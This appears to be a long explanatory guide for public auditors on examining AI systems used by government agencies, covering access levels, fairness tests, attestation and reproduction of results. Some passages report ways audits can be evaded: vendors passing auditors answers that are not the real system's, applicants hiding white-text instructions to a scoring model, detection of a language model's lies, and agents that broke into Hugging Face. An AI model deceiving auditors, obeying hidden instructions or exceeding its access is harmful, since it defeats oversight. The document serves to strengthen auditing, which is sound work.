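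The Act can still help an audit office indirectly. If it obliges an agency to keep logs and instructions for a system, the auditor can demand them from the agency under national audit law. Documentation that stays with the vendor is harder to obtain, which is another reason to include access rights in the contract. The auditor could also ask the market surveillance authority what it found, although the confidentiality rules may prevent the authority from sharing everything.

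Most of this does not apply yet. According to EPR, the European Parliament and the Council adopted the amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, on 16 and 29 June 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for deciding on benefits, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, high-risk systems already in use by public authorities also had until August 2030 to comply.

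Until the duties take effect, an auditor examining an EU benefits agency has to rely on national audit law, data protection law and whatever the agency put in its contracts.

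## How much can auditors establish without full access?

An audit body that relies on older laws and existing contracts will often get only part of what it asks for. How much this matters depends on what the auditors are trying to find out. A few published totals can show that a system treats two groups differently, but auditors may need the developers' own records to explain why.

### Five levels of access

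The table applies five levels of access to the hypothetical benefits agency. Each level answers the question that the one above it leaves open.

| What the auditor has | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published statistics | Did the system flag honest women more often than honest men? | Is the gap wider for women who work part-time? |
| Individual records with the model's outputs | Is the gap wider for women who work part-time? | How would the system score a kind of claim that nobody has made yet? |
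| Query access | How would the system score such a claim? | Are there failures that the test cases missed? |
| The trained model | Which inputs make the model fail? | Did developers count honest mistakes as fraud in the training data? |
| The model with its code, training data and development records | What did developers count as fraud, and why? | Do caseworkers trust the score too much? |

Statistics alone can support a legal case. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes a 2021 investigation by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights into an algorithm used to detect childcare allowance fraud. The institute had only confusion matrices for each gender, which count a model's right and wrong predictions. Its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. At the benefits agency, the matrix for women would show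 120 frauds flagged, 60 frauds missed, 200 honest claims flagged and 4,800 honest claims not flagged. The auditor could calculate error rates from these numbers but couldn't regroup the claims by age or check what staff had counted as fraud.

Auditors can learn less from a trained neural network than its place in the table suggests. Participants at GAO's 2020 forum said that most AI systems are hard to analyze directly, even with full access to the software, data and trained networks.

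Development records can expose a bad decision that is hard to see from outside. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give the example of Facebook's News Feed. Around 2017, one of its formulas for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes", which amplified emotional content. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and an auditor who had read the formula might have asked about it sooner. But such records are weak evidence without the trained model, because developers can use the same data to build models that behave quite differently.

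Systems built on another company's language model don't fit this order neatly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes a middle level of access, typical of an organisation that uses such a model. This level includes the logs, the prompts and the record of an agent's actions, but not the model's weights or training data. The paper places outside regulators one level lower, with access only to inputs, outputs and visible behaviour. A public auditor with a legal right to the agency's records should be able to get the middle level of access.

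### What incomplete data do to a fairness test

Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits to see how far the results drift when auditors get worse data. They built models from two public datasets:

- The recidivism data covered 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia between 2013 and 2015. The model predicted who would reoffend within three years, and the audit compared Black and White people.
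- The healthcare data covered 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State between 2015 and 2018. The model predicted who had public health insurance, so that an agency could direct help to those without it. The audit compared White people with Black and Native American people.

The researchers used 70% of each dataset to build the model and kept the rest for the audit. The complete audit data gave a reference estimate of the gap between groups, with a 95% confidence interval. The researchers then reduced or altered the data and checked how many of the new estimates fell inside that interval. They did this for 100 random splits of the data, and for versions in which they made the gap very large.

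The study compared three levels of access. In the first, the auditor had only confusion matrices for each group. In the second, the auditor had individual records and either the model's outputs or permission to query it. In the third, the auditor had individual records but no outputs, and had to build a copy of the model from a description of its type and settings.

Auditing from totals alone worked well, even after the researchers added noise to protect privacy. Their method, differential privacy, adds a random amount to each count. The average size of this noise is 1/ε, where ε is a parameter of the method, so it is 2 people if ε is 0.5 and 20 people if ε is 0.05. In a sample of 1,000, an ε of about 0.5 was enough for auditors to draw the right conclusion. In samples of more than 5,000, 0.05 could be enough.

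The size of the gap was less certain than its direction. In samples of 1,000, only 20% to 65% of estimates fell inside the reference interval, even when ε was 1. At the benefits agency, noise of 20 claims in each count of flagged honest people could move the ratio between women's and men's rates from about 1.9 to anywhere between 1.4 and 2.6. The auditor would still find a breach of the 1.25 limit but couldn't tell how serious it was.

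Individual records with outputs gave accurate results if the sample was large and complete, but small samples could reverse the finding. When a true gap of 7 percentage points disadvantaged Black people, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records showed a gap in the opposite direction, as did 25% of samples of 500.

Missing information also caused errors. In one test, the researchers deleted 1% of the values in the model's five most important inputs, but only for the disadvantaged group. On average, only 72% of estimates then stayed inside the reference interval. In another test, they removed whole inputs before running the model, starting with the least important. Estimates became unreliable after five to seven removals in the recidivism case and only two or three in the healthcare case. Where the true gap was large, missing inputs made it look smaller.

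Auditors need all of a model's inputs only if they have to run the model. An extract that includes the benefits agency's scores and flags would be enough to compare those results for women and men, even if some inputs were missing.

When the auditor had individual records but not the model's outputs, building a copy of the model worked about as well for a given number of audit records. However, the auditor needed many more records overall, because most went into building the copy. In the recidivism case, the auditor needed about 160% more data to get close to the reference result. The auditor also had to know the model's type and settings, which an uncooperative agency is unlikely to reveal.

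Synthetic data were the least reliable kind of evidence. An agency that doesn't want to release real records can use software to generate artificial ones with similar statistical patterns. The researchers tried four such programs. In data from one, PrivBayes, the groups appeared to be treated equally however large the real gap was. The other three preserved only part of the gap. In the detailed results, which cover three of the four programs, no more than 8% of estimates fell inside the reference interval in any test. Auditors should therefore refuse synthetic data as evidence of fairness, though such data could be useful for checking that a test program runs.

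The researchers' summary of *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025) advises taking a worrying gap between groups seriously even if the data are imperfect, since incomplete data tend to hide gaps. This is good advice when the gap is large and the sample is reasonable. But small samples, or values missing mainly from one group, can also suggest a gap where none exists.

The simulated auditors knew each person's race and whether the model's prediction had come true. Real auditors often lack this information, and the benefits agency knows whether a prediction came true only for claims that staff have checked. The study also covered only yes-or-no predictions and two groups at a time. Comparing smaller groups, such as older women from one region, would take more data, because auditors need at least several hundred records for each group.

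### Is query access enough?

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least get query access, mainly because it produces evidence about the actual system. Training data or a description of the method could lead to many different models, but an answer to a query comes from one particular model. Auditors can also test cases that haven't arisen yet, such as claims after a factory closure. Vendors don't have to reveal their code or data, and auditors can reuse the same test on different models, which keeps the cost down.

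They accept that queries can't reveal what developers intended or whether the developers followed good practice, and that some audits need more than queries. But they think auditors often don't need full access to the development process, because an audit that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to the details of each one.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, where "black-box access" means query access. They point out that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. An auditor who can see the weights can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a mistake, and can find failures that guessing would miss. The auditor can also study each part of a system separately. At the benefits agency, query access to the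 whole system might show that it flags too many claims from one district, but not whether the model or a business rule was responsible.

Queries are also better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Casper and colleagues use the example of a language model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. A thousand neutral answers wouldn't prove that it never does so. Auditors would have stronger evidence that it doesn't if they could look inside the model and found no trace of the user's politics.

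Casper and colleagues propose protecting vendors' secrets by having auditors work in secure rooms at the developer's offices, or over remote connections that let them run their own analyses without downloading the model's weights. They compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts to visit sites in person.

Both sides accept that some audits need more than query access, but they differ over what level of access should be normal. Casper and colleagues worry that if query access becomes customary, regulators will treat it as sufficient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on auditing the leading AI companies, treats query access as the minimum and also says that high-stakes questions may need more, but it notes that developers still decide what access outsiders get.

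Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested the matter directly. Cen also co-wrote the 2024 argument for query access. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of the audited model each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The size stood for computing power. They tried this on three audit questions:

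| Audit question | Seeing inside the model | More queries or examples | A larger auditing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Small gain (error falls by 1 to 3 percentage points) | Larger gain (4 to 10 points, if the auditing network isn't too small) | Larger gain (2 to 10 points) |
| Did the developer send the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | Essential | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little gain |
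| Is a language model's reply a lie? | Large gain, nearly all from one internal layer | Helps most when the auditor can't see inside | Little gain |

The first result supports Cen and Alur. A gap between two groups is a difference in the system's outputs, so auditors learn more from additional outputs than from examining the system's internals.

The second supports the warning by Casper and colleagues that developers could adjust a model's answers to known tests. If the auditor saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the auditing network did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Cen and Alur wrote in 2024 that the results of such audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the vendor connects the auditor to the real system and passes on its real answers. A public auditor can partly check this by submitting old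 claims and comparing the answers with the scores on file.

Auditors trying to detect a model's lies could partly make up for limited access with more data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, they scored 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations and no view of the model's internal layers. With one internal layer and only 100 examples, the score was 0.92. However, detection networks that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on averaged only 0.67 on new kinds, and access to more of the model sometimes made this worse.

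How much access a public auditor needs depends on the audit question, so the auditor should settle that question before negotiating over access. If a vendor refuses to show its model's internals, the auditor can make up for this with more queries when measuring a gap between groups, but not when checking whether the vendor's answers are genuine.

These results are limited because the first two tests used small artificial models with five inputs each. The researchers also didn't test the value of weights, code, training data or development records, so their study doesn't show how much an auditor gains from the last level in the first table.

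The terms of an investigation can matter as much as the level of access. Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation carried out after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

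### Does a code review still take five years?

Deeper access helps only if the audit body has the people and time to use it. One estimate from GAO's 2020 forum was that a code-review audit could take up to five years. A cybersecurity auditor at the forum said that their team needed data scientists to explain what the algorithms did and whether they worked as expected.

The forum suggested working closely with the agency's own developers, which is quick but leaves auditors dependent on the people they are auditing. Borrowing outside experts is safer, and a US federal programme lets agencies temporarily take on staff from universities and state governments.

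The five-year figure was one person's remark, and GAO gives no details of the systems or teams behind it. Reading the code would probably account for only part of that time. If the benefits agency's system has 200,000 lines of code and a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, one person would finish in 1,000 hours, or about seven months of full-time work.

AI coding agents can now do much of that reading. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that they can do everything human reviewers do, at lower cost. They can trace how data move through a program, compare the code with its tests and explain how it works. The paper makes an argument about software companies and does not measure audits, but auditors without programming skills need such explanations of unfamiliar code.

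Auditors would still have to confirm an agent's findings. If it reported 40 possible faults and each took three hours to check, that would add about three and a half weeks. Checking a reported fault is often easy. For example, if the agent finds a rule that flags every claim from one district, the auditor can submit an ordinary claim from that district and see whether it is flagged. A report that the code has no faults is much harder to verify, so auditors shouldn't treat it as proof.

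Agencies and vendors also use coding agents to write software, which gives auditors more to review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers and found that 69% agreed line-by-line review couldn't keep up with code written by agents, while 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did. An auditor may therefore find a system whose code no person has read in full, with no record of how an agent built it.

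Five years now seems far too long to review the code of a single system of this size, if the auditor can use a coding agent and run the software. No one has published how long such an audit takes. Some delays would remain, such as negotiating access. The audit body would also need an agent it could run on approved computers, because sending a vendor's code to another company could breach confidentiality.

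Auditors may not need to read all the code. Casper and colleagues point out that developers' code and documentation save auditors from rebuilding the set-up for their tests, which can take weeks or months.

### Proving which software ran

Remote attestation lets an agency prove which software it used without showing the software to anyone. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes it for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. These agencies have reason to keep the model and scoring guide secret, because applicants could otherwise tailor their applications to score well. But a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency used the model and guide it had approved.

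The proposal relies on hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. The process has four main steps:

1. The agency approves a model, a scoring guide and a prompt, and publishes their hashes in a signed list.
2. The agency loads them into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator can't read or alter. The processor calculates a hash of what the agency loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
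3. An outside verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the published list. The processor's report must also include a new number chosen by the verifier, so that the agency can't reuse an old report.
4. The model scores an application. The protected environment then signs a record that contains the score, the time and hashes of the application and the output.

An auditor with this record can confirm that the approved model, guide and prompt processed the application, and that nobody changed the score afterwards. If the benefits agency's approved list had included the decision threshold, the hash would have stopped matching the list when staff lowered the threshold in April, and the verifier would have noticed.

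Attestation could also help with the weakness in query access that Goyal and colleagues found. Bicakci describes an earlier proposal to run safety tests inside a protected environment, so that outsiders could verify which model was tested and that nobody had altered the results. A vendor could use this method to prove that its answers were genuine without revealing the model's weights.

The proof doesn't show whether the decision was good. As Bicakci stresses, a biased model or a bad scoring guide would pass every check as long as it was the approved one. Applicants might also hide instructions to the model in their documents, for example as white text on a white page. The proposed system removes and records the hidden text it detects, but it can't catch every trick.

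The agency could still cheat if it controlled the list of approved hashes, so Bicakci recommends that an independent body keep that list. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The signed record doesn't by itself show that the agency scored an application only once. A language model can give different scores to the same text, so staff could run the model several times and keep the result they preferred, unless the system also logged every run.

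Bicakci's paper describes a design and has no measurements of speed or cost from a working system. Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical alternative that wouldn't depend on trusting the chip, but they are still too slow for routine use with large language models.

A hash also can't replace the file it came from. If the benefits agency had attested its March model and later deleted it, the auditor could prove that the approved model had scored the claims in March, but couldn't run any claims through it again.

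## What does it take to reproduce a system's results?

If the hypothetical benefits agency kept its March model, the auditor can run the March claims through it again and check whether it produces the same scores. This re-run is the easiest of four tests. The other three are forms of reproduction and need better records and more of the auditor's time.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Innocent reasons for failure | Faults it can expose |
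|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run logged cases | The saved model, its settings and software versions, the logged inputs and outputs | The log rounded an input; a software update changed the arithmetic slightly | An office used its own rules; someone changed the system without recording it |
| Recalculate reported performance | The output and the true result for each case, the exact definition of the measure, a list of the training cases | Staff have since corrected or overwritten case files | Counting errors; test cases that were also in the training data |
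| Retrain the model | The original training data, the code that prepared them and trained the model, random seeds, records of hardware and software | A different seed or a newer software library | Steps that nobody documented, such as deleting difficult cases by hand |
| Rebuild it from its specification | A specification detailed enough to program from, and inputs on which to compare the two versions | An ambiguous specification | Software that doesn't do what the specification requires |

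Re-running the system is a sensible first step because it takes the least effort. But a successful re-run proves only that the system is consistent, since an error in the software will produce the same wrong result again.

### Ten mismatches in 1,000

The auditor picks 1,000 logged claims from March, when the threshold was 70. The sample includes all the claims (about 80) that scored within a point of the threshold and a random 920 of the other 9,920. In the re-run, 990 of the 1,000 claims get the same result as in the log, flagged or not flagged.

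The meaning of a 99% match rate depends on the ten claims that didn't match. Suppose first that all ten had logged scores between 69.6 and 70.4. The auditor discovers that the log rounded claimants' incomes to the nearest £10, while the live system used exact figures. The rounding moved one claim's score from 69.9 to 70.1. The logged results are probably right and the re-run slightly wrong. There are unlikely to be more such cases in March, because the auditor tested every claim near the threshold. The auditor would recommend that the agency log exact incomes, since it currently can't prove that its borderline decisions were correct.

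Suppose instead that all ten come from one local office, which supplied 40 of the 1,000 claims, and that their scores differ from the log by eight points or more. A quarter of that office's sampled claims don't match the log, while every claim from the other offices does. Rounding can't explain this, but the office may have been using an older model or a rule of its own. The ten come from the random part of the sample, which covers about one claim in eleven, so the problem probably affected more than 100 claims that month.

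The auditor should therefore break the match rate down by office, by group of claimants and by distance from the threshold.

### Setting the tolerance first

A tolerance is the amount of disagreement the auditor will accept. The auditor should write it down before the test, because anyone who has already seen 990 of 1,000 results match can decide that 99% is enough.

For a short scoring formula with exact inputs and the original software, the tolerance should be zero. In other cases, the auditor can measure how much harmless disagreement to expect. Here, they could take 500 recent claims with exact incomes and score them twice, the second time with rounded incomes. If the largest difference was 0.4 points, the auditor might set these rules:

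- Each new score must be within 0.4 points of the logged score.
- A flag may change only if the logged score was within 0.4 points of the threshold, and the auditor must list every such case.
- A claim with no stored inputs counts as a failure. Otherwise, the agency could improve its result by losing records.

All ten borderline claims would pass, and all ten from the local office would fail.

### Recovering a decision from a past date

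When a claimant appeals and wants to know why the system flagged them on 8 April, testing the current system may not show why. The auditor has to reproduce the decision the system gave on that date. This is called point-in-time reproduction.

The experts at GAO's 2020 forum wanted outside assessors to receive test results, change logs, other records of updates and key design choices, and a copy of the model or its code. They also warned that an audit is weaker if nobody records when the agency accepted, kept or discarded data and model outputs. To reproduce a past decision, the auditor needs dates on all these records, as well as the claimant's data as the system received them, the threshold and business rules in force that day, the original output and the caseworker's decision.

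The claimant's data are easy to lose. If the claimant moved house in May and staff overwrote the old address, the model might give the claim a score of 57 instead of 64. The auditor can then no longer explain the flag, even though nobody did anything wrong. The agency can prevent this by adding a new dated entry whenever a detail changes and keeping the old one.

With the old address restored, the claim scores 64 again, as it did on 8 April. According to the change log, the threshold was still 70 that day and staff lowered it to 60 on 10 April, so the system shouldn't have flagged the claim. The auditor re-runs every claim from the first half of April with the settings in the change log. The results differ from the original ones only for claims from 7 to 9 April that scored between 60 and 69. Someone either lowered the threshold three days early or wrote down the wrong date. About 40 people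 faced a fraud check in those three days because of a threshold that, according to the agency's records, wasn't yet in use.

### Recalculating a reported figure

To recalculate a figure, the auditor first has to know exactly what it measures. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues note in *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) that there are more than 20 ways to measure the quality of a machine learning model, and that many contradict each other.

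The auditor should also compare the test cases with the training data. Say the benefits agency's developers tested the model before launch and found that 200 of the 500 claims it flagged were fraudulent, or 40%. The auditor also gets 40%, but finds from the claim numbers that 100 of the 500 claims were in the training data. Of those 100, 80 were fraudulent. Of the other 400, only 120 were, or 30%, which is below the agency's 35% target. An auditor without the list of training cases would have confirmed the 40%, because the original arithmetic was correct.

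A figure can also depend on an assumption that everyone who recalculates it will repeat, as in Chicago. The city has more than 15,000 food establishments and about three dozen inspectors, according to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*. In 2015 its health department began using a model to decide which establishments to inspect first, and the city published the code and data.

The city had tested the model on 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014, of which 258 found a critical violation. Route Fifty's *How Chicago Is Catching Restaurant Health Violations Faster* (2015) reported that inspectors had found 141 of these (55%) in the first month. If they had followed the model's order, they would have found 178 (69%).

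*Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) was the first independent analysis to be published. It gives the same 69%, without making clear whether that figure was recalculated, and reports that the model would have found violations 7.4 days earlier on average. The spread is wide (the standard deviation is 25 days), and the model would have delayed some of the inspections that found violations.

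Both figures depend on the assumption that an establishment with a violation on one day would have had the same violation on any other day in the two months. Kannan and colleagues doubt this, because two violations related to food temperature and storage were more common in summer. Recalculating the 69% from the same data can't test the assumption.

The researchers also found a problem with the model's strongest predictor, which was the group of inspectors that had last visited an establishment. One group had found critical violations in 40.6% of its inspections and another in 2.4%. The model put all 99 establishments last visited by the first group among its first 234 inspections. Of those 99, 43 had a critical violation, so the predictor was useful. But the researchers couldn't tell whether that group was stricter or had visited worse restaurants, and they argue that it is unfair to raise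 a restaurant's risk score because of who inspected it.

They also looked at what happened after the launch. If the model were helping inspectors catch violations earlier, inspections prompted by complaints should have found no more violations than before. Instead, the rate of violations found went up in both routine and complaint inspections. Better training may have made inspectors stricter, or the mix of restaurants may have changed, so it remains unclear whether the model helped inspectors find violations sooner in practice.

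As outsiders, the researchers had only a "nearly identical" version of the model, because the city had grouped its inspectors to hide their identities. They couldn't re-run the real schedule, though a public auditor with a right to the city's records could have.

### Retraining the model

Training usually involves some chance. For example, software may shuffle the records or start a neural network with random weights. It generates these choices from a number called a random seed. With the same seed, data, software and hardware, training will often produce the same model, but a different seed will usually produce a slightly different one.

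If the agency didn't record the random seed, the auditor can retrain the model 20 times with different seeds. If, for example, between 37% and 41% of each model's flags are correct, a reported figure of 40% would be unsurprising, but 48% would need an explanation. Developers may have deleted hard cases from the data, or tried hundreds of seeds and reported the best result.

*Auditing Framework of ML Models Applied in Medicine* (Schwarz, 2025) describes a full attempt at retraining. This was doctoral research at a Munich university hospital, not a government audit, but it used the first three steps of the audit process in the white paper by five European audit offices: reviewing the documentation, inspecting the data and code, and reproducing the training, testing and performance measures.

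The system, which other researchers published in 2023, gives early warning of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in intensive care patients. Schwarz and a second rater first used the published material to answer 30 audit questions about topics such as risk management, data and quality assurance. Their agreement was "fair to good", scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

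Schwarz then obtained the four intensive care datasets and followed the developers' instructions for preparing the data, training the models and testing them. The results for the main model on patients from outside its training data were mixed:

| Measure | Schwarz's result | Compared with the published result |
|---|---|---|
| How well the model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.717 | 5.83% lower |
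| Share of alarms that are right | 28.3% | 11.03% lower |
| How long before sepsis the alarm comes | No meaningful values | Comparison impossible |

The best models also ranked in a similar order, and Schwarz concluded that the size of the reported performance was reproducible. That conclusion is reasonable for the first two measures if the aim is to check whether the model works roughly as well as its developers reported. An auditor with a 5% tolerance would have had to fail both. The third measure probably failed because of an error in the code, which Schwarz couldn't identify without the developers' help.

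Schwarz found that differences in software, hardware and code versions mattered a great deal. Some of the code wouldn't run without changes, so Schwarz recorded every departure from the instructions and published packaged copies of the software environment. An agency could save its auditors much of this work by storing such a package with each model, rather than just a list of version numbers.

### Rebuilding from the specification

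In the fourth test, the auditor writes a new version of the system from its specification, without copying the agency's code, and compares the two. The two versions can differ simply because the specification is vague. If it mentions "recent" changes of address, one programmer may count the last three months and another the last six.

The test worked very well on OxRec, a tool the Dutch probation service uses to estimate how likely a suspect or offender is to commit another crime. Staff use it more than 43,500 times a year when advising prosecutors and courts. Its formulas are public, so anyone with the right skills can rebuild it.

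The Dutch justice inspectorate, a supervisory body separate from the national audit office, did this for Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, which the government sent to parliament in February 2026. The inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers to OxRec's questions, more than 2.9 million in all. For each one, it calculated the risk with the published formulas and again in the way the probation service's software did. It found three faults in the software:

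- The software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners. Prisoners' estimated risk was therefore too low, and everyone else's too high.
- It treated prisoners held for less than six months as non-prisoners.
- It used the wrong weight for drug problems when estimating the risk of any new crime (0.512 instead of 0.571).

The first two faults cancelled each other out for short-term prisoners, because the swap gave them the formula they should have had. Correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong formula, which is a good reason to follow the inspectorate's recommendation to recheck the software after every change.

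The version control system, which stores past versions of the code, helped the inspectorate establish that the faults had been there since the service adopted OxRec in 2018. A re-run at any time in those years could have matched the original results perfectly, since the software would have returned the same wrong scores each time.

For the risk of any new crime, about 21% of the combinations fell into the wrong risk category (low, medium or high), with 14.4% too low and 6.7% too high. For violent crime, about 6% were wrong. These figures also include the effect of two questions the service had left out, on migration background and severe mental illness. The software treated everyone as having no severe mental illness, so it underestimated the risk for those who did.

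The 21% is a share of the possible combinations of answers. Each combination counts once, although some describe thousands of offenders and others almost nobody, so the share of real offenders placed in the wrong category could be much higher or lower.

In its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid announced that the probation service had paused OxRec on 12 February. The service had corrected the swapped formulas the previous autumn and would check all the software before using the tool again. The ministry added that nobody could tell whether the faults had changed staff's advice, because human judgement can't be reconstructed afterwards.

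That is true of the advice but not of the scores. If the service still has the answers that staff entered, it can recalculate each person's score and identify those who got the wrong category. It probably has many of them, since Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid suggests that the service could have retrained OxRec with data collected since 2018. Staff's final judgement matched OxRec's in 78% of cases, so the people most worth reviewing are those whose adviser agreed with a wrong category.

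A system can also match its specification and still be unsuitable. OxRec's weights come from data on Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009, and the Dutch service defined 11 of the 13 characteristics differently. For example, volunteering counts as work in the Netherlands but didn't in the Swedish data. OxRec was worse at ranking people by risk in a Dutch validation (0.68, on the same scale as the sepsis model) than in Sweden (0.75). Benbouzid and colleagues warn that checking a system against its developers' own definition of quality can't reveal blind spots in the design.

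### When the output varies

Large language models complicate the easiest of the four tests, because the same input can produce different outputs. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word, or part of a word, and then choosing one. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable word.

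Even then, the output can vary. A vendor's computers often process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the computers add numbers. Because they round as they go, a different order can slightly change the total. If two words are almost equally probable, that may be enough to change which one the system chooses, and every later word depends on that choice.

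Exact matching would therefore fail many systems that haven't changed. The auditor can instead compare the logged output with the distribution of results from repeated runs. For example, the benefits agency might use a language model to sort claimants' letters into urgent and routine. In March, the model marked 82 of 500 letters as urgent. When the auditor runs the same letters through the system 39 more times, the number marked urgent ranges from 55 to 68.

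If nothing had changed since March, the logged run would be one of 40 similar runs, each equally likely to have the highest or lowest count. Its chance of falling outside the range of the other 39 would be at most 2 in 40, or 5%. The auditor therefore has good reason to suspect that the model, the prompt or a setting has changed. The rule also sets the tolerance in advance, provided the auditor chooses the number of runs beforehand.

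If the log had shown 61 urgent letters, the total would have been unremarkable, but the model might still have marked different letters as urgent. So the auditor should also check individual letters, starting with any that were marked urgent in March and routine in all 39 new runs.

The variation may itself be a problem. If the model marks a letter as urgent in 24 of 39 runs, how long that claimant waits for a reply depends partly on chance. The agency could run each letter several times and have a caseworker read any that get different results. It would need to log every run so that staff couldn't keep only the answers they preferred.

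Vendors can also change a model without the agency doing anything. If the name in the agency's settings refers to whichever version is newest, the agency's change log will have no entry when the vendor replaces that version. Where the vendor offers a fixed version, the agency should use it and record its full name. The agency can also run the same 200 test letters every week and compare the results with the normal range, which should reveal a large change within days.

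If the vendor withdraws the model, nobody outside the company can re-run it. An agency can avoid this by using a model whose weights it may download and keep, as long as that model is good enough for the task. Otherwise, the auditor has to rely on stored letters and outputs. The auditor can use these to recalculate how often the model sorted letters correctly in March, but not to find out what it would have done if a claimant had worded a letter differently.

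## Can results be compared when agencies tune the same system differently?

An auditor who has re-run the hypothetical benefits agency's model knows what one configuration does. If other agencies use the same product, a legislature may want to know which of them uses it best. The agencies' own figures often don't show this, because each agency has configured the product differently.

### What differs between agencies

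Two agencies with identical contracts for the same fraud model could still differ in at least six ways:

| Element | How two agencies might differ | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | One flags claims that score 60 or more, the other 75 or more | How much fraud the system catches and how many honest people it flags |
| Business rules | One also flags every claim from abroad | Flags that have nothing to do with the score |
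| Local data | One retrains the model on its own past claims | What a score of 60 means |
| Model version | One installs the vendor's July update, the other keeps the January version | Which claims get high scores |
| Prompts | One asks a language model to summarise each flagged claim, the other asks it to list grounds for suspicion | What caseworkers notice in a file |
| Staff response | One asks every flagged claimant for documents, the other reads the file first and drops half the flags | How many people face a check |

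Staff response is the easiest of these to overlook, because no settings file records it. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises a November report by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales. Some investigators didn't know that a facial recognition match is only intelligence and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. One force could therefore arrest more innocent people than another that uses the same software and settings.

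### Similar figures from different systems

Suppose agencies X and Y each receive 10,000 claims a month and use the same version of the same fraud-detection model. At a low threshold, the model catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. At a high threshold, it catches 50% and wrongly flags 2%. At X, 5% of claims are fraudulent and managers chose the low threshold. At Y, 2% are fraudulent and managers chose the high one.

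| | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X now (low threshold) | 400 of 500 | 950 of 9,500 | 30% |
| Y now (high threshold) | 100 of 200 | 196 of 9,800 | 34% |
| X with the high threshold | 250 of 500 | 190 of 9,500 | 57% |
| Y with the low threshold | 160 of 200 | 980 of 9,800 | 14% |

If the agencies published only the share of flags that are correct, they would look much the same, with Y slightly ahead. They also miss the same number of frauds, 100 each. Yet an honest claimant is five times as likely to be flagged at X as at Y, and a fraudster is much more likely to go undetected at Y. When the agencies swap thresholds, the gap between them grows from 4 percentage points to 43.

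The published figures were close because two large differences nearly cancelled out. With *p* again the share of claims that are fraudulent, *c* the share of fraud caught and *f* the share of honest claims flagged:

right flags / wrong flags = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *c* / *f*

The second fraction depends on the threshold. It is 8 at the low threshold (80% divided by 10%) and 25 at the high one, so the high threshold multiplies the ratio of right to wrong flags by about 3.1. The first fraction depends on how common fraud is, and is about 2.6 times as large at X as at Y. Y's stricter threshold therefore slightly more than offsets its lower rate of fraud.

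### Do the detection rates carry over?

The calculation assumes that, at a given threshold, the model catches the same share of fraud and flags the same share of honest claims at both agencies. This may be wrong, because the agencies may see different kinds of fraud. Fraud at X might mostly involve groups of claimants who share a bank account, which the model detects well, while fraud at Y mostly involves undeclared earnings. Honest claims can differ too. If Y serves a university town, many of its honest claimants will have moved house recently, and the model may give them higher scores as a result.

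The auditor can test how often the system flags honest claims with little work, because staff check the flagged claims and nearly all the others are honest. At Y, the system should flag about 196 honest claims a month at the high threshold. If it flags 490, the rate is 5% instead of 2%, and results from X don't reliably predict results at Y.

The share of fraud caught is harder to test because the auditor has to find the frauds that the model missed. A random sample of 1,000 claims at Y would contain only about 20 frauds. If the model had flagged ten of them, the auditor could conclude only that it catches between about 30% and 70% of the fraud. To get within 10 points either way, the auditor would need about 100 frauds, which means checking 5,000 claims. A cheaper method is to check every flagged claim and a sample of the rest, taking more of those just below the threshold, where missed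 fraud is probably most common. The auditor then weights each group's results by its true size.

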